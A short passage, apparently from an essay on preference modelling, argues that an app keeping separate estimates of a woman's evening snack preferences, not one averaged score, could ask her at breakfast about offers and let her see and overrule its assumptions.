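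A designer can at least keep the different quantities separate. An app that stores only the average of +0.85 will offer the woman a snack every evening, since on average she seems to want it. With separate estimates of +2 and −0.71, it could ask her at breakfast whether she wants to see any offers that night, and let her change her answer later. The designer would still be assuming which of her preferences the app should serve, but she could see and overrule that assumption.
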